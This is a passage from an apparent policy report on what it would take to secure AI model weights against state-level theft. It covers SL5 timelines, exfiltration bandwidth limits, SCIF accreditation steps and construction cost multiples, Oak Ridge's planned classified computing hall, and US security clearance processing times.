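The estimates of how long SL5 would take are closer together than they look. RAND (2024) wrote that the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gave five years only as an example, and it covers development, implementation and deployment, not just research, as people sometimes assume. Five years counted from 2024 would end in 2029.

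Nevo's sprint would take two to three years, so one started in 2025 would have finished in 2027 or 2028. In May 2025, Thiergart aimed to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues now has a target of 2028 or 2029.

They also end at different points. Nevo's two to three years covers a government-wide effort, with no promise that the full-scale facilities would open in that time. They probably could not, because if the feasibility study took six months and the pilots eighteen, two years would pass before construction of the main sites began. One of the sprint's hardware goals is to bring new security technology to at least Technology Readiness Level 5 out of 9. At level 5, a component has worked in realistic test conditions but isn't yet a product that a center can buy.

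Waiting for parts could add to the delay. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relays a warning that waiting times for Chinese-made generators, transformers and other parts may lengthen as China diverts them to its own sites. A 5-megawatt center needs far less electrical equipment than a national facility, but a single missing transformer can still stall the project.

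In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible", but in 2026 it concluded that an SL5 inference site could be built with proven technology. Narrower scope explains nearly all of the change. The 2024 judgment was mainly about models connected to the internet, which RAND thought nobody could defend against the strongest states. RAND expected ordinary users to reach such models through a new kind of tamperproof device that would hold the weights and release only answers, and it knew of no existing version. The 2026 design gives up general connectivity, changeable software and easy physical access. Data diodes and formal methods both existed long before 2024, so a breakthrough in those two years is a less likely explanation.

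A site that only runs finished models also has fewer secrets to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that research ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that a short conversation can pass one on. A training site has to guard against such leaks. An inference site still holds some of a developer's algorithms, but it needs few of the people who understand them.

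Scope explains less about the number of years. A center using "proven technology" need not wait for an invention, but it still needs time for detailed design, purchasing, construction, hiring and testing, and RAND's summary gives no durations for these steps. IAPS is less confident about the technology. It says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its electromagnetic or power signals, and that important defenses still need research funding. RAND's design might compensate by keeping attackers and their receivers far from the chips, but only a prototype could show whether that is enough.

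### Whether anything would hold

The sceptics among RAND's interviewees think no practical set of measures, however many years they took, would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. The attacker needs only one way in, has years to find it, and can try methods that diodes and proofs don't affect. RAND's panel scored the chance that one SL5-type operation could carry out each kind of attack. It gave the top score, a better than 80% chance, to bribery, extortion, placing a spy as a job candidate and putting pressure on the organization.

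Those scores assume a target with the security of an average technology company, so they don't predict what would happen at an SL5 site. They do show where attackers would focus. A design with almost nobody in the machine hall leaves them fewer people to recruit, but people still have to build and inspect the equipment and approve the software.

The eight independent layers in RAND's SL5 benchmark are meant to keep one such failure from being fatal. If an attacker had a 50% chance of beating each layer and the layers were independent, the chance of beating all eight would be 1 in 256. If one corrupt administrator could switch off four of them, it would be 1 in 16. The 50% figure is invented, but the example shows how much the protection depends on independence, which is hard to achieve when a small center has one security chief and a few suppliers.

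It is also hard to know whether the defenses have worked. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A center could go five years without detecting a theft and still not know whether anyone had stolen the weights.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage grants that attackers have big advantages, that strict security slows research, and that companies probably can't protect most of their ideas. But he rejects the conclusion drawn from these objections. He argues that weights are a better target for protection because they are large and because almost no use of a model, even by researchers inside the companies, requires direct access to them. The aim is to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them.

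Brundage compares weights to nuclear weapons and to the secret keys behind secure websites, both of which people have protected while keeping them usable. The keys are the closer comparison, though a key is tiny and can sit inside one device, while a frontier model runs across many processors at once. Still, the aim is more modest than perfect security. For example, if an operation costs $1 billion and succeeds one time in four, a state should expect to spend $4 billion per successful theft. That would deter a government that could train an equivalent model for $500 million. It would not deter one that lacked the chips to train the model at any price, and it deters less as training costs rise.

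A defense can be useful even if it fails. SL5-type operations are scarce, so a state that has to use one on a center gives up another target. A center that stops every cheaper attack also keeps the weights from everyone else, including the many groups capable of SL4-type operations. On this argument, an upgrade keeps most of its value even if the sceptics are right that it can't stop SL5-type operations.

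Delay has value too, because a stolen model is worth less once rivals have caught up with it. The length of the delay depends on how much data can leave the center. RAND's 2024 benchmark allows at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated SL5 network, so copying out the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take 40 months. But RAND warns that a thief might copy only 4 bits of each weight and still have a good model, which would cut the time to 10 months. It also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities, which would cut the time further, to about ten weeks. RAND also requires several people to approve anything that leaves the network.

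An inference-only site can operate under a much lower output limit. A limit of about 3.5 gigabytes a month would make even that smallest theft take three years, while still allowing some 870,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each month. An interpretability group recording 20 gigabytes of activations per million tokens would reach that limit after 175,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a long novel.

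## A university builds a room for classified work

Unlike RAND's design and Nevo's national program, secure rooms (SCIFs) have itemized prices because agencies and their contractors have built them under ICD 705 since 2010. A few American universities have also built or planned SCIFs, and their projects give a rough price per square foot and show how long approval can take.

### A small room in Madison

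In September 2010 the US Commerce Department awarded $741,847 to a Wisconsin research consortium and the University of Wisconsin's research park to build and equip a SCIF, according to the U.S. Economic Development Administration's *U.S. EDA Supports Madison-Milwaukee Corridor Cyber-Security Research Industry* (2010). The finished room was 1,300 square feet and cost about $500,000, according to Government Technology's *Cybersecurity Lab to Open in University of Wisconsin Research Park* (2015). That is about $385 per square foot. A brochure in a 2015 University of Wisconsin staff document lists a conference room for 15 people, six work areas and a basic sound rating, but no radio shielding.

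The grant was larger than the reported cost of $500,000, even though Government Technology describes it as only the largest of several contributions. The reported cost may leave out equipment, or the consortium may not have drawn the whole grant. If the whole grant went into the room, it cost at least $570 per square foot.

The schedule is more worrying than the price. In January 2015, four years and four months after the grant, Cornwall reported in *Shh! Wisconsin seeking to get in on secret cybersecurity research* that the room was finished but empty, awaiting final certification. A room of this size should take months to fit out, so construction can't explain most of the delay. Part of it may have been political, because the state legislature didn't pass a law explicitly allowing classified research on its campuses until 2014. Neither article names an agency that had sponsored the room,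 and nobody yet knew what contracts it would win.

Two larger university projects have public budgets that don't price the secure space separately. Dakota State University planned a 40,000-square-foot building with a SCIF in about half of it, and part of a $30 million gift was to help pay for it, according to JLG Architects' *Dakota State University on the map as a leader in cyber sciences*. The University of West Florida broke ground in April 2026 on a 55,000-square-foot building that will include restricted space for defense research, Lab Design News reports. The state is giving more than $21 million, and part of a $32.5 million award from Triumph Gulf Coast will cover the rest. That puts the whole West Florida building between $380 and $970 per square foot. Madison's price falls within that range, so a research building can cost as much per square foot as a small SCIF even when most of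 it is ordinary space.

The consortium, not the university, owns the Madison room. Cornwall notes that universities often steer classified work to separate laboratories, such as Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory. Some have rules about it, such as a University of Virginia policy, reprinted in the University of Wisconsin document, that keeps research restricted to people with security clearances out of mainly academic buildings. Privately held weights are not classified, so a rule like that wouldn't strictly apply to them. But faculty who object to limits on publication and on foreign students would probably object to a weight enclave for the same reasons.

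### From sponsor to accreditation

The U.S. Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) sets out how the military applies ICD 705. The steps run roughly in this order:

1. A government agency sponsors the room. For a contractor, the sponsor is normally the agency awarding the classified contract, and it states the need for a SCIF on a form called the DD-254, according to the SCIF builder Adamo Security.
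2. A senior intelligence or security official grants concept approval, which certifies that the work needs a SCIF and that no existing one will do.
3. A site security manager writes a construction security plan covering the builders, the materials and the site. The accrediting official, the government officer who will later approve the room, has to approve this plan before anyone awards the construction contract.
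4. A certified government specialist carries out the TEMPEST review while the design is still preliminary, and recommends shielding, filters or neither.
5. American companies design and build the room, using US citizens or permanent residents unless the accrediting official accepts other safeguards. Only citizens who have passed a trustworthiness check may install the alarms. The site security manager can enter at any hour and may have the walls photographed before the builders close them. At riskier sites, observers with Top Secret clearances watch the work.
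6. The site security manager inspects the seals, doors, ducts and shielding, and collects the test reports and drawings.
7. The accrediting official reviews the file and accredits the room.

The directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence bars anyone from using the room for compartmented intelligence until it is accredited, which is the last step. The Navy's construction command, NAVFAC (2022), therefore calls in its slides for accreditation by the day the builder hands over the facility.

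A university can pick a site, hire an American architect and sketch a layout, but it can't start the sponsorship, concept approval, TEMPEST review or accreditation on its own. It also can't sign a construction contract until the government has approved the security plan. The university needs a facility clearance too, which is a government decision that the institution itself may do classified work. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the application, and the government checks who controls the university and clears its key managers. The people who will work in the room need separate clearances. Berkeley gave the facility clearance requirement as one of its two main reasons for refusing classified projects, in a policy that the University of Wisconsin document reprints.

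A center that holds only private weights could skip much of this process. If its own security chief accredited the site, as in the draft SL5 standard, it would need no sponsor, concept approval or facility clearance. That might save years, but officials could not freely tell a university without clearances what they know about its signal leaks, because the U.S. Department of Defense classifies a TEMPEST weakness as at least Confidential once anyone links it to a physical location. The university could still hire private engineers to measure the leaks.

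The rules are also changing. A January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). A memo of May 4, 2026 then removed a planning mechanism that many contractors had tied to that date, the property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports. Version 1.5.1 of the technical specifications, from July 2021, is still the governing baseline. But a SCIF must meet the rules in force when it comes up for re-accreditation, unless the agency head grants a waiver, so a center that builds to the 2021 version may have to reopen its walls later.

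### What the money buys

A SCIF's designers have to protect the floor and ceiling as well as the walls. The standard wall in the U.S. Department of Defense's criteria has three layers of thick gypsum board with insulation between them. It runs from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, continuing below any raised floor and above any hanging tiles, and builders seal it on both sides. Someone outside may hear loud speech faintly but can't understand it. According to the criteria, this protects against accidental overhearing but not deliberate bugging.

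In the United States, a room where secret material stays out in the open while nobody is there needs walls reinforced with metal mesh or plywood. The standard wall is enough if the room has extra protection around it, such as a fenced compound or alarmed offices, or if staff are present at all hours. A machine hall could be staffed overnight to avoid the reinforcement, but the wages would quickly exceed the price of the mesh.

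Much of the work goes into securing the openings. A duct wider than about six inches needs steel bars, mesh or metal baffles to keep a person from crawling through, and a hatch for inspecting them. Because metal can carry signals out of the room, ducts also need a short non-metallic section, and metal pipes need either a non-metallic joint or a ground wire close to the wall. The main door needs high-security locks and heavy sound seals. Sensors cover the doors and the interior, and an encrypted line connects them to a monitoring station. The system has 24 hours of backup power, and guards are close enough to respond within minutes.

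If the TEMPEST review requires radio shielding, builders put a layer of foil between the sheets of wallboard and connect it electrically, without gaps, to shielding in the floor, ceiling and steel doors. The sensitive equipment gets its own power feed, possibly with filters that keep data signals from leaking out along the cable. SCIFs on military bases in the United States don't normally need these measures, but rooms that are off base or share a wall with a non-government tenant may. A room in a university hall could meet both conditions.

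### The Army's multiples

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) bases its building costs on recent construction contracts. Those costs include the conduits for an alarm system but exclude cybersecurity, design, government supervision and installation of the alarm system itself, so a planner has to add security costs separately.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives the most useful published method for estimating the cost of such a room, though it expired in 2014. It expresses the added cost of a SCIF as multiples of the cost of an ordinary office. The planner picks one row each for size, shielding and threat, then adds 0.10 to the construction column for labor in the United States.

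| Choice | Construction | Security during construction |
|---|---|---|
| Size: up to 5,000 square feet | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Size: 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Size: 50,000 square feet or more | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| No radio shielding | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Radio shielding | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Low or medium technical threat | 0 | 0.50 |
| High threat, building hard to attack | 0 | 0.70 |
| Critical or high threat, or vulnerable building | 0 | 0.90 |

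The Corps's example is a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside an army headquarters, with no shielding and a low or medium threat level. An office there would cost $252 per square foot. Making it a SCIF adds $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security during construction, for a total added cost of about $3.2 million.

The cost of the Madison room provides a rough check on the construction multiples. For a small room without shielding, the multiples come to 1.00, so at the 2012 office price the added construction would cost $252 per square foot, or about $505 including the office itself. The Madison room occupied part of an existing building, so its cost should fall between those two figures, and by the lower count it does, at $385 per square foot. It would not fit if the Corps's security charge applied in full, which suggests that the consortium paid for much less surveillance than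 the Army budgets for.

### A 5,000-square-foot machine room

The added cost for a machine room is its floor area times the office price per square foot times the sum of the multiples. The calculation below assumes a current office price of $450, nearly 80% above the Corps's 2012 example. A 5,000-square-foot room is on the boundary between two size rows, and this example uses the row for smaller rooms, which gives a higher cost.

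| Case | Construction multiple | Security multiple | Added per square foot | Added for the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shielding, low or medium threat | 1.00 | 1.00 | $900 | $4.5 million |
| Shielding, low or medium threat | 1.70 | 1.10 | $1,260 | $6.3 million |
| Shielding, critical or high threat | 1.70 | 1.50 | $1,440 | $7.2 million |

A center that expects state-level attackers belongs in the last row. Using the larger size category would lower the $7.2 million only to about $6.5 million. To estimate the cost of replacing a building, the U.S. Department of Defense's guide multiplies by 1.09 for planning and design and by 1.05 for contingencies, which would raise the $7.2 million to about $8.2 million. The Corps's guidance doesn't itemize its multiples, so it is unclear whether they already cover the alarms.

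Commercial estimates are lower than the Corps's. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, or $1.75 million to $5 million for the entire room. Under the Corps's method, the office and security together cost about $9.5 million before design and contingencies. The commercial averages include many large or unshielded rooms and may leave out paid observers. A university running its own project might spend closer to the commercial figures, but it would give up some of the surveillance that keeps a hostile builder from planting a device in the wall.

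Even the higher figure is small next to the computers: $8.2 million would add only a few percent to the capital cost of Isambard-AI.

### Converting a hall or building a new one

Renovating existing space is usually the cheapest way to get a SCIF, unless the building needs structural work or asbestos removal, according to Adamo Security, which put the average cost at $600 to $750 per square foot in 2024. Among new structures, complete modules delivered by truck usually cost the least and rooms assembled from panels the most. Adamo sells this work, so its prices are partly advertising, but the ranking is plausible. The U.S. Department of Defense's criteria let an owner count existing brick or concrete walls toward the standard, which saves money in a suitable building.

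That advice is about empty rooms, but a working machine hall is harder to convert. Pipes and ducts that serve other parts of the building need special approval to cross the secure boundary, so the owner may have to reroute them. Inspectors must be able to check the boundary above the ceiling and below the raised floor, where much of a computer hall's cabling runs. Builders who meet the citizenship rules also need access to all four walls, the floor and the ceiling.

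The biggest cost of a conversion may be lost computing time. If a machine costs £200 million and lasts five years, each month it stands idle wastes about £3.3 million. A six-month closure would waste £20 million, more than twice the added cost of the secure room. A center with a new machine would probably do better to build a second hall beside the first. A center whose machine is due for replacement could convert the hall after the old machine is removed and before the new one arrives, as long as the sponsor and the accrediting official keep to the schedule.

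### Why office prices fit a machine hall badly

The Corps's cost multiples are for offices. A 5-megawatt machine in 5,000 square feet produces 1,000 watts of heat per square foot. If an office uses 10 watts per square foot, the machine room needs about a hundred times as much power and cooling per square foot. The U.S. Department of Defense's criteria include a warning that equipment rooms need special cooling, but it is meant for rooms that produce up to five times as much heat as an office.

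All that power has to cross the secure boundary. At 480 volts, a 5-megawatt supply carries about 6,000 amps, while the office would draw about 60. Any filters on the supply have to handle the full current, and a fault in one could stop the machine.

Cooling is also difficult because air ducts can let radio waves through the shield. A hollow metal tube blocks radio waves longer than about 1.7 times its width and lets shorter ones through. At 10 gigahertz, the top of the range in the draft SL5 standard, the waves are 3 centimeters long, so an air duct wider than about 1.8 centimeters would leak. Builders solve this by filling the duct with a metal honeycomb of narrow tubes. A honeycomb of 1-centimeter tubes needs to be about 4 centimeters deep to weaken the signal by 100 decibels, but it also slows the air, so the fans have to work harder. Liquid cooling needs less air, but its large pipes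 also have to pass through the shield.

The center may need a different kind of shielding, because foil inside a wall is unlikely to reach 100 decibels. That level normally takes a sealed steel enclosure. If the center shields the whole hall to that level instead of each rack, the Corps's multiple of 1.00 could greatly understate the cost.

Other differences make the office figures too high. Nobody needs to discuss secrets in a noisy supercomputer hall, and the U.S. Department of Defense's criteria waive the sound rating for doors to alarmed areas that are not used for discussion. Adamo Security says that a higher sound rating than a project needs can add more than 15% to its total cost. The hall also needs no windows and few desks.

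The estimate would still be wrong if it started from the price of a data center. If an ordinary 5-megawatt hall costs $50 million, the highest multiples in the worked example, 3.2 in total, would add $160 million for security. That is far too high, because most of the $50 million pays for generators, chillers and electrical gear, much of which can stand outside the secure boundary. The added cost depends mainly on the area of the shield and on the number and size of the things that pass through it. Office multiples are a better fit for the room where researchers would sit at their terminals, which could be about the size of the one in Madison. A closer comparison for the machine hall is a real classified computer hall, such as the one at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

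## Oak Ridge's classified computing hall

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee runs some of the world's largest supercomputers for open science. It is planning a separate building for classified work, the Government Computing Facility, to the same SCIF rules as the small room in Madison. The project is the closest real counterpart to a secure research computing center because an institution used to outside users is adding a hall that most of them could never enter. The facility is far bigger than anything a university would build, and ORNL has published only part of its cost.

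### The building and its unnamed customer

ORNL's *Government Computing Facility*, a fact sheet for contractors, describes a building of about 329,000 gross square feet. The main part will have two stories, with two data halls on the upper floor and the mechanical and electrical plant below. A three-story wing next to it will hold operators, researchers and other staff. The power and cooling systems will support 70 to 100 megawatts, or 14 to 20 times the draw of Isambard-AI. The building's design and construction must follow ICD 705.

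The fact sheet doesn't show where the secure boundary will run, which affects the price. If the boundary encloses the whole building, technicians who service the pumps will need clearances or escorts. If it encloses only the halls and offices, every pipe and cable from the plant below will have to cross it.

ORNL calls the building a strategic partnership project, which generally means that a customer outside the Department of Energy is paying. National Laboratories' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory at a glance* (2021) puts such work at $203.4 million in fiscal 2019, about 11% of the laboratory's operating costs. ORNL doesn't name the customer for the new building, and the full cost may be in that customer's budget, which could be secret.

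The project's current status is unclear. Hill, Shillings and colleagues told design firms in *Architect-Engineering Design Support Opportunities* (December 2025) that the conceptual design would be finished that month and that ORNL expected to award a $20 million design agreement in April 2026. The planned size was then about 300,000 square feet. ORNL later listed the construction contract at $200 million, with a solicitation expected in October 2026 and an award in March 2027. But the project was not among the opportunities ORNL was advertising in autumn 2026. The laboratory may have sent the solicitation directly to firms on its bid list, postponed it or dropped it. ORNL has announced neither a total cost nor an opening date.

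In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Department of Energy had stopped pursuing private data centers on its land there. That was a separate plan for commercial developers, so the news doesn't mean the classified hall was canceled. ORNL is still seeking an engineer to design and run supercomputers in a classified environment, according to its job advertisement *Senior HPC Engineer, Classified Computing* (2026), dated December 4, though the advertisement doesn't mention the new building.

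### What $200 million would buy

The listed contract comes to about $610 per square foot, or $2 million to $2.9 million per megawatt. That is very cheap for a data center, even one with no special security.

Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends*, an index by a construction consultancy, puts ordinary air-cooled data centers at $9.9 million per megawatt in Atlanta and $9.5 million in Charlotte, both within a few hours' drive of Oak Ridge. Liquid-cooled halls for AI cost 7% to 10% more, or $10.2 million to $10.9 million per megawatt. At those rates, an ordinary building with 70 to 100 megawatts would cost $710 million to $1.1 billion, and the Oak Ridge contract would cover 18% to 28% of that. A whole project would cost more, because Turner & Townsend's *Methodology* excludes land, utility works, site works, professional fees and the computers themselves.

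Two adjustments narrow the gap. The index covers only the power that reaches the computers, while ORNL's 70 to 100 megawatts may include the power that runs the cooling. If cooling and other losses took a fifth of the total, the ordinary price would fall to between $570 million and $870 million. Research machines also need less backup power than a commercial cloud, since a failed job can run again. Electrical work is 48% of the cost of a liquid-cooled data center, so halving it would save about a quarter. With both adjustments, the low estimate is still over $400 million, twice the listed contract.

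The sum looks small even for a secure office building. At the office price of $450 per square foot assumed earlier, and with the Army Corps of Engineers' multiples for a large SCIF without radio shielding, 329,000 square feet would cost about $250 million, or about $370 million with security during construction. These estimates are a little high because plant rooms need less finishing than offices.

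The listing therefore probably covers only part of the work. ORNL may plan to buy the generators, transformers and chillers under separate contracts, as owners often do with equipment that takes a long time to arrive. It may also plan to equip the halls in stages. The shell and interior finishes make up about 9% of the cost of an ordinary liquid-cooled data center, or $64 million to $98 million for one this size. $200 million would cover those, the contractor's overheads and fees, and roughly 9 to 14 megawatts of electrical and cooling equipment, before any spending on security. A phased plan would fit the fact sheet's description of a data center that can grow with demand.

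The $20 million design agreement, however, suggests that the designers are working on a project about the size of the $200 million construction listing. The agreement is 10% of that listing, close to the 9% that the Pentagon's pricing guide allows for planning and design, but only 2% or 3% of a billion-dollar project. This evidence is weak because a building full of expensive purchased machinery needs less design work per dollar than an ordinary one. The $200 million could also be a rough early number that bids will exceed.

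The computers would be extra in any case. Bid Banana's *Financing Options for Supercomputer Hardware at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2026), a repost of a federal notice, puts the hardware for one new supercomputer, Discovery, at $350 million to $450 million, about twice the construction listing. ORNL wants the secure building to house later computers after its first. If a building housed four generations of computers, its walls and shielding would cost only a quarter as much per generation as if it housed one.

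### An open hall in Virginia and a secret one in Utah

Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Newport News, Virginia, is building an unclassified data center that is much closer in size to a university's. According to Janney's *Jefferson Lab breaks ground on $49M data center* (2026), the building will have 30,000 square feet, including a data hall of about 10,000 square feet and a similar area for supporting equipment. Virginia is paying about $43 million of the $49 million cost. The U.S. Department of Energy's August 2025 environmental review, *Jefferson Lab Data Center as part of the High Performance Data Facility* (2025), provides for up to 5 megawatts of cooling at first.

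That works out to $1,630 per square foot and, if the final design keeps the 5 megawatts, $9.8 million per megawatt. The per-megawatt figure is very close to Turner & Townsend's prices for Atlanta and Charlotte, so an ordinary 5-megawatt hall costs around $50 million according to two independent sources.

The building accounts for only 10% to 16% of the cost of the Virginia project it serves, the High Performance Data Facility. That project, which will help scientists find and combine data held at laboratories around the country, should cost $300 million to $500 million. If the Oak Ridge listing is a similar fraction of its project, the whole project would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion. This estimate is speculative, because the Virginia project is spread over several places and includes much besides a building, but it shows that a project can cost far more than its construction contract.

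The National Security Agency has completed a secret data center in Utah. Its construction budget was about $1.5 billion for about a million square feet, according to *National Security Agency Cyber Security Data Center*, a page by MOCA Services, which prepared cost estimates for the project. That is about $1,500 per square foot, slightly less than for the unclassified building in Virginia.

| Building | Security | Price | Floor area (sq ft) | Per square foot | Per megawatt |
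|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, listed contract only | SCIF rules | $200 million | 329,000 | $610 | $2.0–2.9 million |
| Jefferson Lab data center | Unclassified | $49 million | 30,000 | $1,630 | about $9.8 million |
| NSA, Utah | Secret intelligence site | about $1.5 billion | about 1 million | $1,500 | – |
| Ordinary liquid-cooled hall, Atlanta or Charlotte prices | Commercial | – | – | – | $10.2–10.9 million |

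Utah's lower figure in the table doesn't show that security saves money. The Utah budget is more than a decade old, which explains some of the difference. The million square feet also include administration areas, a visitor center, a vehicle inspection building and a kennel, none of which needs a supercomputer's power and cooling. MOCA's account gives no construction dates and no power figure, which would be needed to calculate Utah's cost per megawatt.

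### Why the price per square foot misleads

Electrical and mechanical work makes up 81% of the cost of a liquid-cooled data center in Turner & Townsend's breakdown, and the amount a building needs depends on its power rather than its floor area. At the rates above, equipment and installation cost $8 to $9 per watt of computing. A building's price per square foot is therefore roughly the structure's price per square foot plus $8 to $9 for each watt of computing per square foot.

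The Oak Ridge building would have 210 to 300 watts per square foot, so equipment alone should cost about $1,700 to $2,700 per square foot, but the listed contract is $610 per square foot for everything. Jefferson Lab's building has about 170 watts per square foot, and most of its $1,630 per square foot probably pays for power and cooling. If the same 5 megawatts went into a 5,000-square-foot room, equipment alone would cost $8,000 to $9,000 per square foot, although the owner would buy much the same machinery.

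The price per megawatt is better for comparing equipment but does not reflect the cost of a secure boundary, which grows with the area inside it. If security added $1,000 per protected square foot, for example, it would add $30 million to a 30,000-square-foot building, about 60% of what Jefferson Lab is paying, but $5 million, or about 10%, to a 5,000-square-foot room holding an identical machine. A center can limit this cost by packing its protected computers tightly and leaving everything it can outside the boundary.

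### The added cost of security

None of these buildings has a published price both with and without security, so comparing them doesn't directly show how much security adds. Even a full price for the Oak Ridge building might not show this. The price of an ordinary building there is uncertain by nearly $400 million, mostly because ORNL gives the power as a range. By the Corps's multiples, making all 329,000 square feet a SCIF would add $220 million at low or medium threat without shielding, or $400 million at the highest threat with shielding. A reader would need the exact power and an equipment list to separate the cost of security from the ordinary cost.

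The Virginia building is a better starting point for a university because its price and size are both known. The calculation below reuses the Corps's multiples and the $450 office price, and varies how much of the building is inside the secure boundary.

| Protected area | No shielding, low or medium threat | Shielding, highest threat |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall only, 10,000 sq ft | $7.7 million (16% of $49 million) | $13 million (27%) |
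| Whole building, 30,000 sq ft | $23 million (47%) | $39 million (80%) |

The size of the protected area matters more here than the level of protection. The multiples are still those for offices, so the figures in the shielded column may be too low. The calculation also leaves out everything outside the building. Utah's inspection building, visitor center and kennel (presumably for guard dogs) show that a high-security site also has costs outside its data halls. Some national laboratories already have fences and guarded gates, but a university campus would have to build them from scratch.

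### Why Oak Ridge is building anew

ORNL hasn't published its reasons for choosing a new building over an existing hall, but capacity is probably one of them. ORNL's *Computing Resources*, a 2013 web page, describes an open hall with over 40,000 square feet of raised floor and over 25 megawatts of power. The new building needs about three or four times that power. ORNL may have expanded the old hall since 2013, but any power added there would serve machines already in use.

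Putting secret work in the open hall would also displace some or all of its users. The rules of the OLCF, which runs ORNL's open supercomputers, cover project leaders from both industry and nonprofit institutions. The partnership arrangement removes much of the incentive to share the hall, because the new customer is presumably paying for its own space.

The new building's separate site may also help with security. It will stand in Melton Valley, away from the main campus. Some of that area is undeveloped. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Construction and Operation of the Talon RnD Facility at ORNL* (2026) describes the plot for another planned building there as old farmland that has grown back into forest. Distance weakens stray signals before they reach an eavesdropper, and builders on an empty plot can inspect every wall before any computers are installed. Few universities have a site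 like this, but a center could get some of the same benefit by putting a small hall in the middle of land it controls.

Smaller conversions do happen. In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) posted an environmental notice for adapting the second floor of existing building 706-3F for classified engineering computing in support of the nuclear weapons agency. A floor of engineering computers is probably much easier to enclose than a running supercomputer. The Oak Ridge project is therefore evidence that a laboratory prefers a new building for a very large secure hall, but not that a university needs one for a 5-megawatt hall.

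### How long a large hall takes

If ORNL keeps to its listed dates, it will award the construction contract 15 months after the conceptual design ends. The schedule leaves only six months for the detailed design, from the expected design award to the solicitation to builders. Either bidders will price an unfinished design or the dates will slip. Hill and colleagues require the design team to have ICD 705 experience and may favor bidders who have it themselves over those who rely on a partner for it, which narrows the choice of firms.

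Jefferson Lab offers the best guide to construction time. The U.S. Department of Energy completed its environmental review in August 2025, the ceremonial groundbreaking was in June 2026, and construction was due to begin later that year and last about 18 months. The building should be ready around the middle of 2028, nearly three years after the review. According to Janney, the facility inside will not be operational until 2030. Isambard-AI's team planned to finish in under a year using prefabricated modules, which suggests that such modules can save a lot of time when they don't need accreditation.

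The Oak Ridge building will probably not be ready before 2030, and a delayed solicitation would push the date later. Eighteen months of construction from a March 2027 award would end in September 2028, but the building has eleven times the floor area of the one in Virginia, its builders must work under a construction security plan, and accreditation comes after construction.

A university building a 5-megawatt hall would have a much smaller job. It could reasonably use Jefferson Lab's three years as a baseline for a conventional building, then add any extra time that the security plan, shielding tests and accreditation require. On that baseline, a center that started in early 2027 would have a conventional hall in early 2030, just after the draft SL5 standard's target of 2028 or 2029. To meet the target with a secure hall, it would need a faster construction method or a suitable hall it already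 owned.

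## Cleared staff: the US clearance system as a bottleneck

If the hall holds classified material, the people who work in it need security clearances. A Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee, a category that includes university staff, now takes eight months on average. Most of that wait can overlap with the three years of construction, so it need not delay the opening. The bigger problems are how many people a hall needs at all hours and how many current staff can't apply.

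### One applicant, from form to decision

A systems engineer who has never held a clearance can't apply for one alone. To employ that engineer in its secure hall, a university needs a facility clearance and a classified contract that requires the access, and its security officer then opens the case. ClearanceJobs, a job site for cleared workers, reports the average clearance times that officials presented for contractor staff in September 2026.

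| Stage | What happens | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Security staff check the engineer's questionnaire and send it to investigators | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | Investigators search records and, for Top Secret, interview the engineer and people who know the engineer | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | An official weighs the file and decides | 126 days | 117 days |
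| Total | | 243 days | 197 days |

The 20 days may not include the time the engineer spends on the questionnaire. Applicants typically take 3 to 10 days to fill it in and another 2 to 5 to correct any mistakes, according to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). If investigators reject the package, for example because fingerprints are missing, fixing it takes another 12.5 days on average. Investigators rejected 2.9% of cases in spring 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which tracks the government's reform of vetting.

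The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. It recently worked through much of its investigation backlog, but the finished cases then piled up at adjudication. By March 2026, about 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases were waiting for adjudicators, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). At the same meeting, the head of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office said that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, so the delay mostly affects people who will be cleared.

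Automation may shorten the process. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. But even if the investigation took no time, the average Top Secret case would still last 146 days if nothing else changed.

The engineer may also need separate approval to access compartmented intelligence, the material that SCIFs hold, and some agencies require a polygraph test for it. Contractors complained at the March meeting that this step had been inefficient for over a year. An Air Force pilot program cut the time this step took by 60% to 80%, so much of the delay seems to be administrative.

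### Why other official figures are shorter

Several official figures are well below 243 days, and someone planning a hall could easily choose the wrong one. Some cover only one stage, and others leave out the slowest tenth of cases, as was the government's standard practice until 2026.

| Official figure | Days | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor staff, Top Secret, September 2026 | 243 | All stages, all cases |
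| Contractor staff, Top Secret, October to December 2025 | 227 | All stages, fastest 90% |
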